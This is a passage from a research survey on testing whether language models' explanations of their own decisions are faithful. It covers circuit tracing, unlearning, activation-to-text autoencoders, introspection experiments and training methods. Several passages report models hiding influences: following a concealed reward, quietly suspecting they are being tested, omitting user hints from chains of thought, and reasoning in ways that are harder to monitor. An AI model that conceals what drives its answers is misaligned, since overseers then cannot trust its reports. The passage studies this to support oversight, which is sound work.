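| Mistral 7B | 48% | 3.7% | 17% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22% | 1.8% | 9% |

Accidents could therefore explain much of the result for Llama 3 8B, but not most of the result for Llama 3.2 3B. The estimate may be too high because some of the other questions depended on the same facts as the unlearned sentence.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret, because the explanation may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness, provided the changes they observed were not accidents. They could test only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which leaves out cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer.

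People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer were a poor guide to the sentence's measured importance, with a correlation of only 0.15. The test is also limited, because an answer may depend on the knowledge in a sentence even if the network uses that knowledge in a different way from the one described.

### Descriptions written from activations

A third approach produces the text from the activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h (a long list of numbers) and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and its reconstruction:

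E[ ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖² ]

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The two copies could have done this with a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also became better during training at revealing facts that the researchers already knew. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test, and a model that just read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

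Editing a description gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, converted the edit back into numbers and added these to the model's activations. Odd answers were then more common than after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not tell the model which answer to give, so the description had apparently captured a belief that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

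Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared some descriptions with circuit traces. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a trace confirmed this. On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also indicated that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected one.

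However, the descriptions contain many false details. One named a Korean chronicle that did not appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. The researchers could measure these error rates only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not contain.

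Even an accurate description of an activation covers only what it represents at one point, not the algorithm that produced it. It might include the estimate "near 92" without showing how the network combined that estimate with the last digit. Reading activations may still become more important as models reason without text. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra made limited use of "recurrent depth", a technique likely to make its chain of thought harder to monitor, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

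### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that failures like the one in the addition example follow from how the models work. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again to generate the explanation, as it does for any text. A genuine explanation would draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to this information while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect the process. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still not based on this information.

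Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe, and proposes that chatbots attach a warning to them. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

It is doubtful that the model has no access to its internal computation, though the conclusion would follow if it had none. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model that is writing an explanation can draw on activations from when it formed its answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them to describe itself. An explanation without such access could also be correct, if the model had learned how it usually decides. LIME does not use activations either, and Sarkar counts it as a genuine explanation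 method. Access would not guarantee accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

### Experiments on introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a report counts as introspection only if it depends causally on the internal state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this dependence by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, such as oceans, to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model could not get the answer from the text.

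*Introspection or entropy?* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. That is unreliable, but hard to explain as guessing because there are so many possible concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms in similar experiments. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned through training to name injected concepts, including ones it had not been trained on.

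Another of Lindsey's results is closer to explaining a decision. Some models could use a memory of their earlier intentions to tell their own words from words he had inserted into their responses.

Other researchers interpret the injection results more cautiously. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong but not say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, so the models may only be noticing that something is unusual.

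Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did equally well, so success did not require access to the activations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

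The injection experiments show that a model's internal states can sometimes inform what it writes about itself, but not that it can report why it made an ordinary decision. An injected concept is a single, artificially strong signal, while a choice between two job candidates may depend on many weak influences. A model can also name the concept without explaining how it affected anything. A more direct test would trace an ordinary decision, find a self-explanation that matches the trace, and then check whether altering the traced features changes both the decision and the explanation.

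### Why internal evidence is also local

A circuit trace establishes a mechanism only for the prompts that the researchers studied. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of these successes. They describe the published cases as proof only that a mechanism exists. The addition example therefore shows that Claude can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not how often its explanations are wrong.

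The tracing tool is also an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model without the corrections for individual prompts. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next token only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match exactly on one prompt, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer.

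The replacement model can also merge steps that the original model keeps separate. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in symbols, one version of the tool showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The version used for Claude condensed such chains into a single step, which makes the diagram easier to read but may misrepresent the original model's path.

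The fixed attention patterns cause a more serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The trace showed little more than that the answer B came from a feature active on the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A separate investigation found features that seem to mark the correct option, and experiments on the model showed these were crucial to its answer. Many experiments on self-explanations use multiple-choice questions, so the tool may miss the part of the computation that those explanations are about.

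## Whether different tests agree, and whether training on one carries over to another

Two tests of the same explanations can disagree for at least three reasons. First, they may use different neighbourhoods, which can reverse the ranking of two explanations, as in the loan example. Second, they may define faithfulness differently. The loan explanation "because there is a guarantor" passes a test of whether the factor it names affected the decision, but fails a test of whether it names every factor that did, because the model would also have refused the applicant if their income had been below 25. Third, the difference may be noise, since a language model's answers vary between runs and every test uses a limited sample.

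To identify one of these causes, a study has to hold the other two constant. Training experiments can help. If researchers train a model to do better on one test and its score on another also rises, the two tests probably reward something in common. If the second score doesn't change, the model may have learned only what the first test rewards.

### Testing the tests

Researchers usually can't check whether a faithfulness test is accurate, because they don't know which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this by giving models false information. Suppose one copy of a model is given the information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation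 of the first copy's answer, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which a test that assigned scores at random would do about half the time.

Zaman and Srivastava examined seven tests. Four of them alter a chain of thought and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. If the model relies on the chain, cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots should lower that probability, while paraphrasing it should not. The table shows how often two of these four tests, and CC-SHAP, gave the faithful explanation the better score. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

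| Test | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the chain with dots | 82% / 28% | 55% / 55% | 43% / 27% | 52% / 47% |
| Paraphrasing | 56% / 56% | 56% / 51% | 61% / 58% | 51% / 54% |
| CC-SHAP | 56% / 60% | 32% / 94% | 54% / 51% | 49% / 54% |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring above 50% in all eight cases, although the difference was statistically significant in only five. Replacing the chain of thought with dots usually identified the right explanation for Qwen but the wrong one for Gemma on the same task of answering questions about facts. Comparing the two models' scores on this test would therefore show very little about which model's explanations are more faithful.

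Tests that give only a pass or a fail scored far below 50%, probably because of ties. Zaman and Srivastava counted a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation scored strictly higher, and a pass/fail test often gives both explanations the same result. One such test, a version of Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test, scored 0% on every task. The test that replaces the chain with dots scored 0.8% on Qwen's facts as a pass/fail test, compared with 82% when it used probabilities. These scores show that pass/fail tests often can't distinguish the two explanations in a pair, but not that they rate the wrong one higher.

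The results also depend on whether the models used the false facts. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation each altered model assigned a higher probability. It was the supposedly faithful one nearly always for the factual questions, but less than half the time for the analogies. The CC-SHAP results on analogies, 32% and 94%, are therefore hard to interpret.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) obtained known answers differently. They designed tasks whose output reveals intermediate steps the model must have taken, then compared those steps with the chain of thought. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most tests did little better than guessing, and did worse on longer chains. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best test of whole chains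 scored 0.70, and a different test scored best on individual steps, at 0.59. Neither kept its advantage in other settings.

Human labels are a weaker substitute for known answers. The annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as contradictions and missing steps. They could not see what happened inside the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies. A test that agrees with these labels may only detect badly written reasoning.

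Two tests may disagree because at least one of them measures something other than faithfulness, such as how sensitive a model is to damaged text. Comparing the tests with each other can't show which one is wrong.

### Different verdicts on the same text

Young isolated the effect of what counts as acknowledging a hint more directly, by having three systems judge the same 10,276 chains of thought. The chains came from twelve models, and in each one the model had switched to an answer suggested by a hint. A list of 38 text patterns classed 74.4% of the chains as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models for the chains that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked whether the chain presented the hint as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7% as doing so.

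The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the combined system, which accepted 98.9% of its chains, but seventh under Claude, which accepted 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The gap between the combined system and Claude was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. A typical chain mentioned that a professor had suggested B, then described a careful analysis that also arrived at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude did not, because the chain presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Among the 2,034 cases with this type of hint, the combined system accepted 883 that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions. The model had switched to the hinted answer in every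 case, so Claude's stricter standard is probably better for a reader who wants to know why it switched.

With hints in metadata, the disagreements were more balanced. Claude accepted 297 chains that the combined system rejected, and the combined system accepted 151 that Claude rejected. Young had no human labels to check these judgments against, so some of the disagreements may reflect mistakes by the judges rather than different standards.

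Tests can also measure different things, so their verdicts can differ without contradicting each other. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed one test because they didn't mention a hint, and applied two other tests to them. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B when black squares marked the hinted answer. Unlearning a step of the chain changed that model's answer in at least half of the cases they could test. All of these verdicts may be correct, since a chain can omit the hint and still influence the answer. The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the unlearning test works on only some of the questions.

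### Optimising one test and measuring the others

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built FaithMATE, a framework for studying what happens when developers try to improve explanations. Comparing scores on existing explanations doesn't show this. FaithMATE covers "contextual" tests, which alter the chain of thought or compare influences on it, and a "parametric" test, which alters the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. The parametric score is the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer.

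The researchers had a model write several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and ran all the tests on the trained model. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

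| Trained on | Measured on | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| One contextual test | Parametric test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Parametric test | Contextual tests | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One test that alters the chain | Other tests that alter the chain | 96 of 144 (67%) |

If the tests had nothing in common, about half of the scores would have risen by chance. The tests therefore seem to overlap, but two tests that both alter the chain did not agree especially well. Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric test as the more reliable training target, but the counts give little support for this. The parametric test's 85% is hardly better than 83%, and it excludes one combination of model and training method that did badly on the logic questions.

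The gains were also small. Training on the dots test raised the parametric score on the science questions by an average of 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain of about 0.048 from training on the parametric test itself. Some of the rises are probably noise, and higher confidence may explain others. The trained models answered more of the science questions correctly, and when a model gives its answer a higher probability, that probability can drop by more when someone damages the chain.

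The clearest conflict was between the mistake-insertion and paraphrasing tests. Training on the mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because the mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping the same answer. Combining the weight changes from two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B made the conflict plainer. The best combination raised the score for cutting the chain short from 0.12 to 0.38, but moved the paraphrasing score further from its ideal value of zero.

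FaithMATE used the same questions for every test, so it can show that a conflict comes from the tests. It can't fully determine whether the tests conflict because they define faithfulness differently or because they examine different neighbourhoods, since each test creates its own altered chains. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the tests is valid. In the thesis that includes this study, Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task.

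### Training models to identify the important word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of social media posts, the topic of news items, and the logical relation between two sentences. For each text, the researchers masked one word at a time and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used this word to write a model explanation in one of three styles:

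- attribution, which names the word;
- redaction, which repeats the text with the word blacked out;
- counterfactual, which replaces the word so that the answer should change.

The training examples covered single-word changes to texts from one task. An explanation passed the test if the change it described reversed the model's decision.

On new sentiment posts, the larger model's pass rate rose after training from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. The 26% for attribution is close to the 30% for explanations that the researchers built from the most influential word. Even those explanations failed most of the time, because removing a single word often isn't enough to reverse a decision. On the sentence-relation task, however, the larger model's pass rate for counterfactuals fell from 24% to 19%.

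The gains carried over between styles. For example, a model that had learned to name the important word also became better at blacking it out or replacing it. This doesn't show that tests measuring different things agree, because the three styles differ only in format. All of them depend on finding the same word, and all three tests check whether changing it reverses the decision.

The gains from training carried over less well to new inputs. Attribution training on sentiment raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points on sentence relations and 4 points on news topics, but the other two styles mostly did not improve on unfamiliar tasks. When the models could use several words, only attribution improved consistently at each number of words. Since the pass rule stayed the same, the change of task probably caused these failures. Doi and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so their results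 don't show how much the smaller differences would vary between training runs.

### Training chains of thought to predict another answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded explanations for simulatability. In their main setting, a model answered a question that contained a hint, and an observer model read its chain of thought and predicted the first model's answer without the hint. The first model was trained to imitate chains that led to correct predictions. When a chain led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it, usually to acknowledge the hint's influence, and training made the original chain less likely.

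In one example, a user described a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut, asked whether this was a big deal, and said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its chain of thought but answered no without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but an observer could tell, because it reasoned that the answer should be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

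To score this, Hase and Potts combined two rates: how often the observer correctly detects that a hint changed the answer (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it raises a false alarm (the false positive rate, FPR). The score is

√( TPR × (1 − FPR) )

so a model can't do well by blaming every answer on the hint. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. An observer that saw only the answers did no better than before, which indicates that the chains had changed and not the decisions.

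The gain carried over to some new inputs. Qwen3-235B's score on general-knowledge questions rose from 35% to 70% for types of hint absent from its training. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained on general-knowledge questions, gained 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But all of these hints supported an answer. For hints that opposed one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts present this as a failure to generalise, but they also describe training on these hints, which would mean that the model failed to learn from them directly.

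In a second setting, the observer predicted answers to related questions written by a language model, such as the same question about different entities. Training on these questions raised accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the model's answers had simply become easier to predict without the chain of thought. Hase and Potts found no transfer between hints and related questions in either direction.

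This is the best evidence that neighbourhoods matter. In both settings, faithfulness is measured by whether an observer can predict the model's answers, and the comparison between hints for and against an answer also used the same model, dataset and scoring rule. Hase and Potts averaged their main results over five training runs, so noise is unlikely to explain gains of 30 points or more in one neighbourhood and almost none in another.

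### Training models to mention what changed their answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models for mentioning an inserted phrase if the phrase had changed their decision, and for omitting the phrase if it had not. This penalises both incomplete and unsound explanations. Some insertions were random words, such as "secretly" in a sentence about a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Others were opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They trained each model on one kind of insertion, using questions about sentence relations and social situations, and also tested it on two datasets not used in training.

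The table gives the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A value of 1 means that explanations mentioned exactly the insertions that changed the decision, and 0 means that mentions were uncorrelated with those changes.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets: before | After | New datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
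| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, while training on random words hardly did, possibly because the opinions follow a few fixed templates. "My teacher believes the answer is A" looks the same whatever the question, so a new dataset changes less of what the model has to recognise.

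Training carried over even less well between kinds of insertion. Llama's score for random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after it was trained on opinions. The other three combinations showed no clear gain on the familiar datasets. Cheah and colleagues say the 0.18 came from training on random words and testing on opinions, but their detailed results show that it came from training on opinions and testing on random words. This undermines their suggestion that random words teach a more general rule about disclosure.

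The reward and the test used the same meaning of faithfulness, so the neighbourhood is again the likely cause of these failures. The 95% margins of error were mostly between 0.02 and 0.07, too small to explain the larger contrasts, though they account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. The size of the gains is less certain, because Cheah and colleagues labelled each insertion as influential or not before training, and the model's decisions may have changed since. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

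A separate experiment trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. After training, Qwen's answers correlated with the truth at 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. But when these models explained their decisions, they still failed to mention the influences they could now detect when asked, and often wrote that the word had no effect. Both tasks used the same kinds of insertion, so a different neighbourhood is unlikely to be the cause.

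## What an evaluation of an explanation system has to specify

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1% said that a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reduces many existing tests of faithfulness to three choices: which inputs the tester compares, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. It argues that the general demand for faithfulness does not determine these choices, so the tester has to justify them by how people will use the explanation.

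### A worked evaluation

Suppose a care home uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. The model shortlists a woman who has a care certificate, four years' experience and a current job. Its explanation is "because she has a care certificate and at least two years' experience". The model also rejects people who have been out of work for over a year, unless they have at least six years' experience. The explanation leaves out this rule, and the tester doesn't know about it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model always gives the same answer to the same application.

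The tester first states which claim the explanation is taken to make, because the same explanation can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another. It could mean only that the certificate and the experience affected this decision, which the tester could check by removing each of them from the application. But future applicants will probably conclude that the model shortlists everyone who has both and rejects everyone else, so the tester chooses to test that general rule. A claim about the steps inside the network would need evidence from the network's internals.

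Next, the tester specifies the inputs, a measure of distance and how often each kind of input appears. Here the inputs are last year's applications, drawn at random, and the distance is the difference in years of experience. The tester makes these choices before reading any explanations. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead has a language model read each explanation and derive five predictions to test. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may then get an easier test than one that describes a broader policy.

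Inputs that are too far from the original input can test something other than the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the example of a follow-up question about whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include.

The tester also names the reader who turns the explanation into predictions, because another reader might draw different conclusions from the same words. Here the reader is one version of a language model with fixed instructions. It has to treat the explanation as the whole rule and answer "shortlist", "reject" or "can't tell". It answers "can't tell" for applicants with certificates from abroad, because the explanation doesn't indicate whether these count. The tester records such cases, because otherwise an explanation too vague to yield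 any predictions would count as having no errors.

As a baseline, the same reader makes predictions without the explanation. Its only information is that the model shortlisted the woman, so it predicts "shortlist" for everyone. For the first three rows of the results table, the tester drew applications until the reader had made 300 predictions from the explanation.

| Applicants tested | Can't tell | Predictions | Wrong without the explanation | Wrong with it |
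|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 years' experience, in work | 6 | 300 | 130 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 years' experience, in work or not | 10 | 300 | 145 | 15 |
| All applicants | 25 | 300 | 166 | 6 |
| Certificate, 2 to 5 years' experience, out of work for over a year | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row came from a search. The reader got 15 people's results wrong in the second row, and the tester noticed that all 15 had been out of work for over a year. The tester then drew 40 more applicants like them, and the explanation was wrong about every one. The tester should report this result next to the averages, because an average error of 2% over all applicants doesn't reveal it. It is only the worst result found, since the explanation may also fail for groups that the tester didn't think to examine.

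The average error fell from 5% to 2% when the tester included applicants with any amount of experience. A long break doesn't change the model's decision for applicants with less than two years' experience, whom it rejects anyway, or for those with six years or more. Error doesn't always grow with distance, so the tester has to measure it at several distances.

The baseline also depends on what the reader already knows. If the job advertisement asked for a care certificate and two years' experience, a reader who had seen it would make the same predictions without the explanation.

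### What 300 tests without an error establish

The explanation made no errors in 300 predictions about people in work with three to five years' experience. If its true error rate for this group were 1%, the chance of such a result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. No errors in 300 independent draws therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of draws, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

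This limit applies only to the neighbourhood that the draws came from. In the example, adding people who were out of work raised the measured error rate to 5%, with the range of experience unchanged. The draws also have to be independent. Ten edited versions of each of 30 applications make 300 tests, but the tests are not independent if edits of the same application tend to succeed or fail together, as is likely.

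These results all concern a single explanation. To test the whole system, the tester could draw 300 decisions at random and try each decision's explanation on one new application from its neighbourhood. If there were no errors, the system's average error rate would probably be below 1% for that mix of decisions, but one explanation in 200 could still be wrong every time.

The 95% figure also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the system. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for generating explanations, each with a true error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one prompt produces no errors in 300 tests is about 63%. A developer who reports only that prompt's result will seem to have shown that its error rate is below 1%. The final test therefore needs inputs that were not used to tune the system.

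### Explanations that overfit their neighbours

A method can also fit an explanation too closely to a small sample. A line can pass through any two points with different inputs, so a line fitted to two neighbours has no error on them, however badly it predicts a third. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, point out that LIME can create as many new variants of an input as it needs. Some other methods use one finite set of real records for every explanation and give more weight to those near the input. When few are nearby, the explanation may describe chance patterns in the sample.

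Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a limit on this effect. They take a real input and measure how well the explanations of nearby inputs predict the model's output for it. On average, and leaving out constant factors, they show that with high probability

error on new inputs ≤ error on the sample + ρ · R · ln m

Here m is the number of records. R measures how flexible the simple explanations are and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all the same and √m if none overlap.

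With 10,000 records, ρ lies between 1 and 100, so if R is 0.01, ρ · R lies between 0.01 and 1. In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers 1% of the inputs, ρ is about 10 and ρ · R is about 0.1. If the neighbourhoods don't overlap, more data will not make the bound useful, because ρ grows as fast as R shrinks.

Small neighbourhoods are easier to fit, as the earlier examples with x² showed, but this result gives a reason not to make them too small. Li and colleagues also trained neural networks on several public datasets and explained them with linear surrogates. As the neighbourhoods widened, the surrogates' error on the sample rose, but in most cases the gap between that error and the error on new inputs narrowed. Over some ranges of width, the error on new inputs fell.

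The theorem covers only the average over many explanations, so a particular explanation may still be bad. With many features, the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, and the bound then becomes trivial. The theorem also doesn't cover self-explanations, though a developer who repeatedly adjusts a self-explanation system to suit the same few neighbours runs a similar risk that its explanations will fit those neighbours but not others.

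### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

A tester can also choose an acceptable error and search for the neighbourhood, instead of choosing a neighbourhood and measuring the error. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) gives a method for doing this with surrogates. A surrogate counts as faithful at a point if its output is within a chosen margin of the model's. The method searches for a large box around the original input in which the surrogate is faithful at, for example, 99% of points. The box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as "0 to 12 months out of work", so people can check whether the explanation covers them.

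Their algorithm starts with the range over which each feature can vary alone, then combines the features step by step. Whenever it finds an error inside a proposed box, it looks for another box that excludes the error. It accepts a box only after a run of random draws with no errors. For 99% faithfulness with 95% confidence, one such test needs

log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1

draws, which rounds up to 299. This is the same calculation as the rule about 300 draws. Because the algorithm may test many boxes, and one could pass by luck, it makes each test stricter than this to keep the overall confidence at the chosen level.

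Havasi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always efficiently find the largest box, or even approximate its size to within a fixed factor. With D features, the number of model evaluations needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30.

The proof constructs one pattern of errors for each of these choices. Each pattern differs from a common starting pattern only in its own part of the input space, and these parts don't overlap, so one evaluation can check for at most one pattern. On average, finding the right one takes about half as many evaluations as there are patterns. In practice, the algorithm returns a large box that may not be the largest. For linear explanations of random forests (models that combine many decision trees), it used about 16,000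 evaluations on a dataset with four features and 245,000 on one with 30.

A small box can show that an explanation left something out. Havasi and colleagues took explanations that gave a feature no weight and tested them on two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The boxes extended much further along that feature for the model that ignored it. In the care home example, a box for the woman's explanation would stop at around 12 months out of work, which would reveal the missing rule.

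However, the guarantee treats all points in the box as equally likely, including combinations of values that no applicant has. The 1% of the box where the surrogate may fail could contain far more than 1% of real applicants. The method also needs numerical features and a surrogate that gives an output for each point. For a natural-language explanation, a reader could supply those outputs by using the explanation to make predictions. A tester could then apply the method to fields such as months out of work, but not directly to the wording of an application.

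### Whether usefulness is a better standard

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, because language models' answers vary between runs, depend on formatting and may stay the same when a tester removes the relevant words. They proposed paying more attention to actionability, meaning whether explanations help people make informed decisions and act effectively. For example, a doctor might use a model's arguments for and against several diagnoses without treating them as a record of how the model works.

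In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the people who will use their findings, specify what those people could do with them, and compare the results with those of simpler methods. This is a good test of whether an explanation is worth providing.

The objections to existing tests are reasons to design them better. A tester can repeat runs to deal with random variation, and can measure the effect of formatting separately. The objection about removed words doesn't apply when the tester compares complete, real applications. Herrewijnen and colleagues also leave out tests in which an observer predicts the model's decisions. They regard these tests as rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility.

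Usefulness cannot replace faithfulness, because a text can be useful even if it gives a false account of the decision, as with the misleading highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. In the care home example, getting a certificate would improve many people's chances even if the model had invented the explanation and its advice was right only by chance.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows that people's impressions of explanations can mislead them. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics questions. Each condition had 25 participants. Some participants saw arguments for the answer written by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in producing it. Participants rated these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached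 its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

Arguments for and against an answer seemed to help people judge it. Participants who saw only R1's answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With V3's arguments, they accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. These differences could be due to chance, because each condition had only about 200 judgements. If they are real, a text can help people decide whether to accept an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model produced that answer.

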